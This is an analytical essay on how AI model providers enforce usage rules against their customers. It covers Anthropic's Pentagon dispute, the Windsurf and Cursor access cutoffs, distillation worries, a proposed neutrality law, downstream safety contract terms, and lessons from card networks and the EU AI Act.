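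Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. The entire $200 million, even if paid in one year, would have been about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and it was less than 1% of what the company earned in the first nine months of 2026. The larger danger was that other customers would leave, because Hegseth had implied that companies doing business with the military would have to stop dealing with Anthropic. After reading the formal letter, Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were therefore unaffected.

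When Anthropic refused, it didn't know how broad the order would be, so it risked much more than $200 million to keep two rules. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus later warned of possible "material revenue losses" from the government's actions. The dispute is good evidence that a provider will sometimes keep a safety rule at a substantial financial cost.

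The dispute with the department is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat a large company that broke its rules. The department was asking Anthropic to remove two restrictions from a contract, and the public argument was about future uses, so Anthropic did not have to investigate a breach or decide on a sanction. The dispute was also public. If Anthropic had given in, its employees and other customers would have known within hours, and its reputation for caution would have suffered. A provider that quietly gives a large customer another month to fix a filter runs much less risk of exposure and damage to its reputation, and the audit studies also support this.

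The department also had powers that no ordinary customer has. A software company unhappy with a usage policy can switch providers, but it can't order other customers to switch too. The department's powers make Anthropic's refusal more impressive, but they also make it harder to know what Anthropic would do if only revenue were at stake.

Other providers were willing to take the work. ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted the same contract while claiming to have identical guardrails. Both could be true if OpenAI relied on existing law or technical limits to prevent the uses that Anthropic had banned by contract. But if Congress or a court made one of those uses legal, a limit based on existing law would no longer prevent it, while a contractual ban would still apply. It is also hard to see why the department rejected Anthropic's guardrails if OpenAI's were identical.

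By mid-June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). It also said it would no longer depend on a single AI provider. Anthropic had kept its model out of uses it considered dangerous, but it could not stop the department from asking a competitor. A buyer with several providers will also be in a stronger position the next time one of them objects to a use.

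The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on two separate legal grounds, so the company sued in two courts, with mixed results. In August, a federal judge in California found one of the designations to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a national-security risk. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reported that Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

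The second ruling may make other providers more cautious about refusing the government. A company that keeps a restriction could lose federal work and then lose in court. That pressure has little to do with how much revenue a customer brings in, but it could affect the policy in the same way.

### Favor or better compliance?

No leading AI provider is publicly known to have suspended one of its largest customers for a safety breach. This may be because providers are lenient toward large customers, or because large customers can afford better safeguards and so follow the rules more closely.

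Suspension rates would not be enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a provider has 1,000 small customers and 1,000 large ones, and suspends 5% of the small ones but only 1% of the large ones. At least three different situations could produce the lower rate:

| Customers | Broke a rule | Breaches found | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Large, if they comply better | 20 | 20 | 10 |
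| Large, if the provider favors them | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Large, if the provider can't see their traffic | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Outsiders would see ten suspensions of large customers in each of three cases. In the first, large customers comply better, and the provider suspends half of the customers it catches, whatever their size. In the second, the provider favors large customers, catching as many of them as small ones but letting 90 off. In the third, the provider can't see much of large customers' traffic, perhaps because they more often have zero data retention. It treats the breaches it finds the same way for all customers, but misses four out of five by large ones.

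The kind of breach matters too. A large bank may forget to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, while an anonymous account may try to generate abuse material. A fair provider would warn the bank and ban the account. A provider may also call a large customer before restricting its access, because someone at the provider knows whom to call. The call gives that customer an advantage over a company like Belo, which had to use a web form, but it could also be the quickest way to end the harm.

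A better test would compare how long customers of different sizes had to fix the same kind of breach, and whether they lost access. Providers have not published such records. Anthropic, at least, should be able to produce some of them. It told investors that rule-breakers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, so it must have matched its enforcement records with customers' payments.

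## What happens when the provider competes with its customer?

A large customer can suddenly lose its advantages if one of the provider's rivals buys it. Its product and users stay the same, but serving its requests now helps a competitor, and the provider can no longer expect the customer to stay.

In the removal rule, the purchase lowers m, the profit the provider gives up by removing the customer. Suppose a coding tool earns the provider $40 million in profit a year and the provider expects to keep it as a customer for three years, so m is $120 million. A rival then buys the tool and will probably move it to its own model within six months, which cuts m to $20 million. If weakening the tool is worth $30 million to the provider, the provider would keep the customer before the sale but remove it afterward, even though nobody has broken a rule.

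Anthropic and OpenAI have each faced this decision over a coding tool.

### Windsurf

Windsurf sells a coding tool with an AI agent that writes and edits software. Its users could choose among models from several companies, and the default was a version of Claude. By April 2025, Windsurf's annualized revenue had reached $100 million and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. On May 5, the press reported that the two companies had reached a deal, though neither announced one.

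About a month later, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would withdraw most of the company's direct access to Claude within five days. Direct access meant that Windsurf bought Claude from Anthropic and included it in its own subscriptions. In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which its later owner, Cognition, still hosts, Windsurf said it had some capacity from other suppliers but not enough. It stopped offering the affected models to free and trial users and discounted Google's Gemini as a substitute. Anyone could still use Claude in Windsurf with an API key from their own Anthropic account, which was already the only way to use the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.

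Windsurf said it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity". Some frustrated users left for its competitors.

Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan said the company wanted lasting partnerships and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and adding more with Amazon.

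OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal. On July 14, Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, agreed to buy the rest of the company. Two days later, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

This timing suggests that ownership mattered more to Anthropic than capacity. The cutoff also saved less computing power than it might seem, because programmers who bring their own API key use the same chips as those who don't. But Anthropic may well have added capacity during those six weeks, so Kaplan's second reason could have been partly true.

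### Cursor

Cursor was a much larger coding tool, and may have been one of Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. In June it agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares, and it completed the purchase on August 14.

Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12. It invoked a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end a contract when someone buys the other. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the clause gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel, and it chose the latest date it could. November 12 was 90 days after the purchase closed, so the limit may have been 90 days. Until then, Cursor could keep using the models it had, but it would get no new ones, starting with Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

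OpenAI said it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It cited Twitter's breach of a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that his company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also said it relied on custom contracts with large partners to keep their products safe "at scale", and that more capable models such as Astra made it more accountable for how customers used them.

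Musk replied that he "couldn't care less". Michael Truell, a Cursor cofounder who had become a SpaceX executive, said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, a figure many developers on X found hard to believe. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor, escalating feud with Musk* that he also said the two companies were talking. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor.

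If Truell's 5% figure was right, OpenAI could not have hurt Cursor much by removing its existing models. Withholding Astra may have mattered more, because programmers tend to want the newest model and Cursor's competitors could offer it.

OpenAI extended the November 12 deadline when it arrived, then dropped the plan on December 2 (Reuters, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*, 2026). SpaceX had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build", and the tool now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). OpenAI said technical progress by both companies had made possible a new agreement with stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs.

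| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Rival buyer | OpenAI; purchase reported but never completed | SpaceX; purchase completed |
| Notice | Five days at most | 76 days, then an extension |
| Main reason given | Lasting partnerships; scarce computing power | Distrust of the new owner |
| Effect | Most direct access lost for about six weeks | New models withheld; existing ones never cut off |
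| What ended the dispute | A different buyer | A new contract |

Cursor probably got better treatment because it had negotiated its own contract. The clause that let OpenAI end that contract also gave the company a reason to set a date well in advance. But OpenAI could also wait without losing much, since it was still earning money from Cursor and was already withholding the model it most wanted to protect.

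### Training on a rival's answers

OpenAI's most specific worry was distillation. A company that saves enough of a model's answers can train its own model to imitate them, without access to the original's parameters or training data.

Distillation can cost far less than developing a leading model. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each total 2 billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 at $25 per million tokens, plus the cost of the questions. A company that makes a coding tool could pay even less, because its users have already paid for the answers. It can also see, for example, whether the programmer kept the code and whether the program ran, and use this to select the best answers for training.

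Although a provider can detect a stranger who suddenly sends a million exam questions, it can't easily detect distillation by a coding tool, whose ordinary traffic already consists of a huge number of varied, difficult questions. The breach happens later, on the customer's own servers, when someone trains a model on the saved answers. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) therefore considers it reasonable for OpenAI to look at who owns a customer, but notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

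Providers try to make a model's output less useful to copiers by hiding the step-by-step reasoning it often produces before answering, which is especially valuable for training. 송 (2026) reported for the Korean news site Wikitree that better defenses against distillation were a condition of the December deal, and that the success rate of attempts to extract this reasoning had fallen from 54% to 0.2%. If that is right, OpenAI used engineering to solve part of a contract problem. Customers can still train on the final answers, though, which is presumably why OpenAI also wanted stronger contract terms.

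A ban on building competing products covers much more than distillation. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug in another company's chatbot isn't training a model on the answer, but may still be helping to build a competitor.

### Blocks on other model makers

Anthropic has enforced its ban on competing products against other model developers. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice and helped improve safety, and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

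This exception matters because OpenAI had also used Claude to compare how models respond to dangerous requests. A provider that enforced a commercial rule without exception would make it harder for others to find faults in its model.

In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI employees from using Claude through Cursor. In a memo that became public, an xAI cofounder told staff that Cursor had described this as a new policy toward all of Anthropic's major competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan call it an abuse of Anthropic's position, because Anthropic had blocked its customer's customer. Their criticism seems too harsh if xAI's engineers were using Claude to build Grok, since Anthropic's terms had long forbidden that and buying through Cursor shouldn't be a way around them.

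By August, SpaceX owned both xAI and Cursor, and Anthropic was offering Cursor more computing power. Anthropic may have kept blocking xAI's engineers while serving Cursor's other users. But Kaplan's argument against selling Claude to OpenAI seems to apply equally to a tool owned by the maker of Grok. IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Cursor better than Windsurf because it wanted access to SpaceX's computing power. This is plausible because Anthropic and SpaceX were already partners, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

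Google reportedly limited Meta's use of its models in 2026. Meta uses Google's models but also makes competing ones, so even ordinary rationing could look like an attempt to hold back a rival.

### Telling a safety reason from a pretext

A provider that wants to weaken a competitor may prefer to say that it is protecting people. Outsiders can't read its motives, but they can ask some questions about what it did:

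- Did it name a rule, and say who broke it and how?
- Did it treat similar companies the same way?
- Could the customer have fixed the fault and kept its access?
- Would a cutoff have removed the danger?
- If access came back, had the danger gone away or had the business relationship changed?

For Windsurf, the answers all point to a commercial decision. Anthropic named no breach, and Windsurf could do little about the problem, which was a buyer that hadn't yet announced a purchase. Another coding tool with a rival owner later received more computing power. Windsurf regained access after its owner changed, with no reported change in its safeguards. But Anthropic openly gave a commercial reason and never claimed to be acting for safety, so it can't fairly be accused of using safety as a pretext.

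Cursor's case is harder to judge. OpenAI named past breaches, but by other companies that Musk controlled, and both look commercial. xAI's breach was distillation. Twitter's appears to have concerned OpenAI's access to Twitter's data, which Musk said in December 2022 he was pausing, so it had nothing to do with how anyone used OpenAI's models. OpenAI mentioned no case in which Cursor or its users had harmed someone.

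A provider can still reasonably count a new owner's record against a customer. SpaceX could have ordered Cursor to hand over its stored answers, and Cursor's earlier good behavior wouldn't have prevented that. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have refused every rival, since it said in 2025 that Anthropic could still use its API. The difference in treatment may therefore have reflected Musk's record as well as competition. However, OpenAI had also spent much of the year fighting Musk in court, and it sells its own coding tool, Codex, which IDC expected to benefit from the cutoff.

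The planned cutoff would have removed only part of the danger, because programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys. OpenAI would then have had a contract with each programmer and could have traced abuse to a particular account, which helps with safety. But the models' answers would still have appeared in software SpaceX owned, so the arrangement would have depended partly on SpaceX not collecting them.

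OpenAI's handling of Astra fits a safety reason better. The company had linked Astra to serious hacking risks, and a provider might sensibly keep a dangerous new model from a partner it distrusts while continuing to supply older ones. In December it supplied Astra after agreeing on new protections, so SpaceX did get a chance to fix the problem. This supports OpenAI's claim that its concerns were real. But we would also expect this if OpenAI had threatened to leave to get a better contract, and the contract's terms are not public.

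The Cursor dispute looks mainly like an argument about distillation, though there also seems to be a real safety concern about Astra, which OpenAI explained in little detail. OpenAI could have strengthened its safety case by naming a safeguard that Cursor lacked.

A provider can pass some of these tests dishonestly. Most products break some rule, so a provider that wants to remove a rival can usually find a violation to cite. Equal treatment is much harder to fake, but it is also the hardest to check because outsiders rarely know which other companies broke the same rule and kept their access.

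### A duty to treat customers alike

Ramzanali and Rajan propose limiting this power with a legal neutrality rule, which would forbid providers from discriminating unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers. They model it on the American law that has applied to telephone companies since 1934. It would cover prices, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to new versions of a model. A provider could still sell faster service at a higher price, but it would have to offer the same choice to its competitors.

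The rule would also apply when a provider deals with its own products or with companies it partly owns. SpaceX, for example, would have to sell Grok to other coding tools on the terms that its own tool receives. The proposal includes a sample bill with some specific bans:

- giving affiliated companies priority when computing power is scarce
- charging customers for switching or for using several models at once
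- using a customer's private business information to compete with it
- bundling a model with products it doesn't need

The bill could change pricing as well as cutoffs. It would require providers to publish their prices, including discounts, and their policies on refusing service, so large customers could no longer negotiate secret discounts. The bill also counts discounts and free trials as part of the price, so a startup without a well-connected investor might challenge credits that a provider offers only through certain venture firms.

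Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from restricting Windsurf. It probably would have, but the bill doesn't define "similarly situated", so Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was in a different situation from an independent one. OpenAI would have had a better argument about Cursor, whose new owner had admitted that one of his companies broke OpenAI's terms. In a later article, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue more firmly that a provider shouldn't be able to cut off a customer because the two compete elsewhere. Wheeler is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and internet companies.

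Europe's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from favoring their own products. But Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

### Exceptions for misuse and security

The proposal would let providers refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries or named on government sanctions and security lists. Providers could also follow court orders and other laws. The last exception covers "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity" and security incidents.

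The sample bill words this last exception badly, though Congress could easily correct it. Its literal meaning is that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against such activity, but Ramzanali and Rajan clearly mean that nothing prevents a provider from doing so.

The exception also doesn't cover harm that is careless but legal. FoloToy's teddy bear talked about sexual fetishes because its maker had weak safeguards, and nobody has suggested that the maker was malicious. OpenAI could defend a suspension under the general rule by showing that it would suspend any toymaker in the same position. But that might be hard to show the first time a new kind of product caused harm, because there would be no similar case to cite. An explicit exception for safety rules that a provider publishes in advance and applies evenly would fix this. The new exception should not cover commercial rules,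 because a provider could then label its ban on competing products a safety measure.

### Objections to neutrality

Providers don't always have enough computing power for everyone, as Kaplan said about Windsurf. A neutrality rule can allow for shortages if it governs how the provider divides the computing power it has. Suppose four similar coding tools each want 25 units and the provider has 80. It could give each tool 20, or give three of them 25 and the fourth 5. Both options use all 80 units, but only the second could put a company out of business. Equal shares aren't always fair, since a customer that committed to a long contract has a reasonable claim to be served first. The provider could meet that objection by offering the same contract to everyone.

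A broader objection is that companies should be free to choose their customers. American antitrust law generally lets them refuse to sell to anyone, even rivals. A company may also invest less in a new model if it must sell that model to competitors. The case for an exception depends on how badly customers need any one provider. Some experts think no provider will keep its lead long enough to abuse it. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that even a few months can decide which startups survive, because each new leader has a temporary monopoly.

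The two coding tools give each side some support. Windsurf lost users within days of losing Claude, which many programmers then considered the best model for coding. Yet Windsurf survived, and according to Truell, Cursor could have lost OpenAI's models with little trouble. A small startup that relies on one model has more to fear than either, but it is also less likely to attract a hostile buyer. Its main danger is that the provider launches a similar product.

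The most serious objection for people who use these products is that a duty to serve could weaken safety enforcement. A provider might avoid removing a customer because the customer could sue for discrimination. In the earlier example, a provider that counted future revenue would remove the tutoring company once the chance of traceable harm passed 3.25%. If removal also brought a 10% chance of a lawsuit that cost $1 million, the threshold would rise to 8.25%. Large customers would gain the most protection because they can afford better lawyers.

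How much the rule would make a provider hesitate to suspend a customer's product depends on who can enforce it. Ramzanali and Rajan leave that open, suggesting a federal agency, state attorneys general or private lawsuits as options. A provider would hesitate less if only an agency could bring a case, and if the provider could suspend a dangerous product first and justify the decision afterward.

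Neutrality could also make enforcement stricter. The sample bill forbids "undue or unreasonable preference" as well as unfair refusals. If a provider suspended a small toymaker for having no filter but gave a company it partly owned another month to install one, the toymaker could complain of undue preference. But the provider could also comply by being equally lenient with both, so the rule would protect children only if the provider had a separate reason to keep its standards high.

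## Which contract terms keep safety duties in force downstream?

A contract can do more than a neutrality rule to protect children who use a toymaker's products, because it can specify how the toymaker must protect its users and what the provider will do if the toymaker doesn't. A neutrality rule could make a provider treat two toymakers alike, but the provider could still be careless with both. Even a strict contract term can fail when one party depends too heavily on the other to risk losing it.

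### Rules for the startup's own users

A flow-down clause would require the tutoring company to put the provider's rules in its own terms of service, which would give the company a clear right to close a student's account. The company would do most of the work, since it would write the terms and handle the complaints.

Few fourteen-year-olds read terms of service, so a useful clause also sets requirements for the product. OpenAI's clause on synthetic voices comes close to this by requiring the customer to bind its users, disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and keep the signs of AI origin that OpenAI adds.

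The startup's dependence on its own customers can defeat a flow-down clause. If one school district provides half of the tutoring company's revenue and objects to a rule, the company may quietly waive it. The provider can guard against this by barring the company from signing school contracts that override the safety rules.

A declared use is a written statement of what the product does and who it is for. It makes a breach easier to prove. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, a school may use Claude only for educational purposes and may give access only to its own employees. A school that gave its pupils access to the account would be in breach regardless of what the pupils typed. A provider that found a toddler's toy running on an account declared as office software could show a breach without proving that any conversation was harmful.

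Declarations take the startup some time whenever its product changes, and the provider needs staff to read them. A provider eager for new customers may accept "chat assistant" as a full description. A startup with only one model may also describe its product blandly because it fears refusal. It would have more reason to be candid if an accurate declaration entitled it to a warning before any suspension.

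Contracts covering products for minors need further duties. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred customers from letting minors use its services without a parent's consent. Consent doesn't make an answer suitable for a child, so the contract should also require filters and testing that includes long conversations, where the toys PIRG tested did worse. A startup short of cash will be tempted to skip the tests, so a provider that already gives it free credits could reserve some of them for testing.

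### Information, audits and incident reports

Anthropic's customers must cooperate with "reasonable requests for information", including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. This duty matters most when the provider has no stored conversations to read. But the clause sets no deadline, and a customer that brings in a lot of revenue can argue for months about what is reasonable.

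An audit right lets the provider, or an expert it appoints, inspect the customer's product. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let a customer ask once a year for an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security, but OpenAI didn't ask for a similar report on the customer's safeguards.

A $15,000 audit would be much harder for a company with eleven employees to afford than for a large customer. The provider could ask small customers for a test account and a short checklist, pay for random inspections itself, and charge only large customers for a full audit. If the provider also competes with the customer, an outside auditor should do the work and report only on the safeguards, so that the provider doesn't learn other details of the rival's product.

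The general terms require customers to report some incidents, mainly threats to the service. Anthropic's customers must promptly report a compromised account or an attack that could disrupt the service, and OpenAI's customers had to report unauthorized access. Neither agreement's reporting clause mentions harm the product has caused to a child.

Dependence gives a startup a strong reason to keep quiet about such harm. Suppose the tutoring company discovers that its filter has failed, and a suspension would cost it $150,000. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the provider will find out and suspend it, its expected loss from staying silent is $7,500. If reporting the failure carries a 20% chance of suspension, the expected loss rises to $30,000. A duty to report therefore requires the provider to promise not to suspend a customer for a failure the customer reports promptly and fixes, except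 where people are still in serious danger.

### Sanctions and appeals

OpenAI's older terms promised reasonable efforts to let a customer resolve a problem before suspension. By May 2025, OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to give notice first, and to restore access promptly once it had verified that the problem was fixed. As in Anthropic's terms, the 30-day period for fixing a material breach delayed only termination, not suspension. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* lists three grounds for suspension in the newer version: a legal requirement, a violation, and the need to prevent harm.

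The time a customer gets to fix a breach should depend on the danger to people. One workable scale for the tutoring company would be:

| Breach | Provider's first step | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| No notice that students are talking to an AI | Warning | 14 days |
| Filter often misses unsuitable answers | Block the affected feature | 3 days |
| Sexual content involving a child, or a threat to someone's life | Suspend at once | Access returns after a verified repair |

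Immediate suspension hurts the startup and cuts off students who did nothing wrong, so the provider should suspend only one user or feature when that is enough to stop the harm.

A large customer can get around this scale by asking for repeated extensions. The contract could allow only one extension and require a written reason from someone outside the sales department.

Payment terms can also help by reducing what a provider loses when it removes a customer. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment became due immediately if the contract ended, unless the customer had ended it because of OpenAI's breach. In the earlier example, removing the very large customer cost the provider $60 million ($50 million in profit and $10 million in other costs), and a scandal would have cost it $400 million, so it would remove the customer only if the chance of traceable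 harm exceeded 15%. If a commitment secured $30 million of the profit, removal would cost only $30 million, and the threshold would fall to 7.5%. The provider might still have to sue for the money, and the same term would make it cheaper to remove a rival on a pretext.

A quick appeal limits the damage from mistakes, but Anthropic's commercial terms don't include one. They provide for up to 45 days of informal talks, followed by arbitration. The tutoring company has sales of $24,000 a week, so it could lose about $154,000 in sales before arbitration began. It could ask a court for an emergency order, but Parler tried this and failed.

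A better clause would require the provider to tell the customer which rule it broke, show it an example, and have someone who didn't make the original decision answer any appeal within one business day. The staffing would be feasible. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, which 26 people working full time could have handled at half an hour each. In the next six months Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts, so if appeals grew as quickly, it would now need about 200 people. The deadline should be the same for every customer with a live product, or those with account managers will get their answers first.

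### Who pays when someone sues

Anthropic's terms make the customer pay for lawsuits over policy breaches or over what the customer and its users typed in. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was harsher on startups because it made customers cover any claim related to their applications, even if they had followed every rule. Requiring insurance for children's products would make a small startup's promise to pay more reliable, and the insurer would ask its own questions about safeguards.

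OpenAI also promises to defend API customers against copyright and similar claims over the model's output. Under the November 2026 version of its terms, a customer loses that protection if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filters or safety features. OpenAI could make a similar offer for injury claims and share the cost of a lawsuit with customers that used its safeguards. FoloToy, which didn't use OpenAI's filters, would not have qualified. Such an offer would give a startup a reason to keep a filter on even if it thought OpenAI would never check.

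Free credits can leave a startup with less protection. Because Anthropic caps its general liability at a year's fees, the cap seems to be zero for a startup that has used only free credits. Anthropic also promises to defend only "paid use" against intellectual property claims.

### When the startup is sold

Anthropic's customers need its consent to transfer their contracts. But a buyer usually acquires a startup by buying its shares, which leaves the startup as the contracting party, so this clause may not apply. The change-of-control clause that OpenAI invoked against Cursor covers a sale of shares, but it only lets the provider end the contract. It does not keep the safeguards in place if the provider continues the contract.

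A safety clause could instead require the new owner to confirm the declared use and the safeguards within 30 days, and to name a person responsible for them. The provider could then judge the buyer's plans for children's safety separately from its status as a rival.

Some duties should also outlast the contract. Anthropic's terms list the sections that survive termination, including confidentiality and the promises to pay for lawsuits. The trust and safety section isn't listed, though a general phrase preserves any term that must survive to serve its purpose. If the tutoring company left Anthropic, it could still have years of Claude's answers on its website. The contract should explicitly keep the rules on harmful content in force for those answers.

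### Separate grounds for safety and business

One clause allows Anthropic to suspend a customer for breaking the usage policy, building a competing product, or becoming materially more expensive to serve. Of these three grounds, only the first is mainly about protecting people.

Separate clauses for safety and competition would allow different deadlines. A provider may need to act within minutes if a toy is talking to children about sex, but a customer building a rival product isn't an emergency. Separate clauses also make it harder to use safety as a pretext, since a provider that invokes the safety clause has to name a danger and accept a repair. A customer that trusts the stated reason is more likely to spend its time fixing the product than looking for another supplier.

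Some breaches raise both commercial and safety concerns. Unapproved resale costs the provider money and hides who is using the model, and distillation can copy a dangerous ability without its safeguards. In such cases the provider could cite both clauses, but it should have to meet the safety clause's conditions to cut off access immediately.

### Stricter terms for riskier abilities

Providers can also reserve risky abilities for customers they have checked. Anthropic's current policy includes a Cyber Verification Program, according to ConductAtlas. Researchers doing authorized work that could help either defenders or attackers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Under its Service Specific Terms, Anthropic may attach extra conditions to such programs, and customers must accept those conditions before they get access.

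The same document lets Anthropic designate some systems as "Covered Models" and store and review everything a customer sends to or receives from them. This applies even if the customer otherwise has zero data retention or buys access through Amazon or Google, so it closes two large gaps in monitoring for these models.

Tying the duty to the model also makes it harder to negotiate away. A bank's size doesn't entitle it to less monitoring under the standard terms, though a custom contract could allow it. The drawback is that customers with confidential material have to either let Anthropic keep it or use a different model.

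Withdrawing a restricted ability works poorly as a sanction on a startup whose entire product depends on it. Few competitors may offer an equivalent, so the startup would close without it, and the provider may hesitate to withdraw it.

Tiers could also protect the homework tutor's students. A provider could automatically give every account that declares a product for minors a version of the model with stronger filters.

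### How card networks make banks answer for merchants

Payment card networks have faced a similar problem for decades. An online shop that accepts Mastercard has an agreement with a bank, which sends the shop's payments into the network. If the shop sells something illegal, Mastercard can fine the bank.

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) sets out the fines. A bank may owe $200,000 for each merchant with illegal or "brand-damaging" sales, or $2,500 a day if it can prove that the breach began less than 80 days before Mastercard notified it. If a bank earns $5,000 a year from a merchant, a 2.5% chance each year of the full fine would cancel that profit on average.

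Mastercard may reduce the fine for banks that catch breaches themselves or hire an approved monitoring company. For a breach that had lasted 30 days, the fine could be:

| What happened | Bank with an approved monitor | Bank without one |
|---|---|---|
| Bank found and stopped the breach first | $0 | $0 |
| Mastercard found it; it stopped within two business days | $18,750 | $56,250 |
| Mastercard found it; it continued longer | $75,000 | $75,000 |

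AI contracts lack this kind of reward for honesty. Mastercard also normally gives a bank five business days to send its records and a plan to fix the problem, and the bank risks further fines if it misses the deadline.

Banks must register merchants in risky categories, such as online gambling and pornography, before processing their payments. For each merchant, the bank describes the product, lists every web address and pays $500 a year. Visa requires banks to certify every quarter that these merchants comply. Visa's rules for Chile require separate approval for each of the riskiest categories. *Visa Updates Guidelines for Adult Content, Dating, and Escort Services* (Feebeck, 2026) reports that one of these categories now includes AI-generated adult content.

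Visa has to rely on an intermediary, as a model provider does when it sells through a cloud. Visa acknowledges in *Combatting illegal activity* that it can't see the specific goods in each sale.

A model provider could write similar terms for cloud companies and other resellers, which can afford to pay a fine. A $200,000 fine would put the tutoring company out of business. When a startup buys directly from the provider, only a government could fine the provider for signing up a careless toymaker.

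Banks that drop a merchant for a serious breach may also have to add it to a shared list that other banks consult. AI providers have no comparable public system. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI could share information about a suspended customer's abusive content when reasonably necessary to protect others, so it could perhaps have warned FoloToy's next supplier. But if providers had a shared list, a mistaken entry would affect a startup's dealings with all of them, which would make a fast appeal even more important.

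Card networks depend on banks too. Visa raised the thresholds in its fraud and dispute program in 2026 and lowered the fees, as payment companies continued to give it feedback, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. Visa had also changed how it calculated the ratios, so the higher thresholds didn't necessarily loosen the rule, though the changes may have been a concession.

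### When fines remove too much

Heavy fines give companies a reason to remove anything doubtful. On July 11, 2025, the Australian group Collective Shout asked payment companies to stop serving game stores that sold games about rape, incest and child abuse. Four days later Steam, the largest store for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content". It told developers to comply with payment processors' standards, as 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reported.

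Itch.io, a smaller store, went further and hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. This affected thousands of games, and the store gave their creators no advance notice, according to GamesRadar+'s *Itch follows Steam in conceding to scrutiny from our payment processors*. Collective Shout had based its count of offending games on user-added tags, according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*.

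Visa's stated policy is to process any legal sale. But Mastercard's rule also prohibits sales that it believes may damage its reputation, so a bank can't be sure that a legal game is safe to support. Suppose a game earns a store $300 a year and the bank would pass a $200,000 fine on to the store. The store would do better to remove the game if it thought the chance of a fine was more than 0.15% a year.

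404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticizes payment processors but notes that they also pushed out AI image models that people had used to make sexual images of real people without consent. AI contracts should therefore attach the largest penalties to narrowly described harms and leave the provider's reputation out of the safety clause.

### What the law adds

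Laws can impose some of these duties regardless of the contract. Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to inform companies that build on those models about their abilities, limits, and usage policies. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine model providers on August 2, 2026. Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents, which gives them a reason to demand reports from their customers.

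Startups have their own duties under the Act. Since August 2026, people must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Stricter rules cover high-risk uses, which include grading students and deciding on admissions. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these rules too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The rules would require a model provider and a startup that uses its model to grade admission essays to agree in writing on the information and technical access the startup needs to comply.

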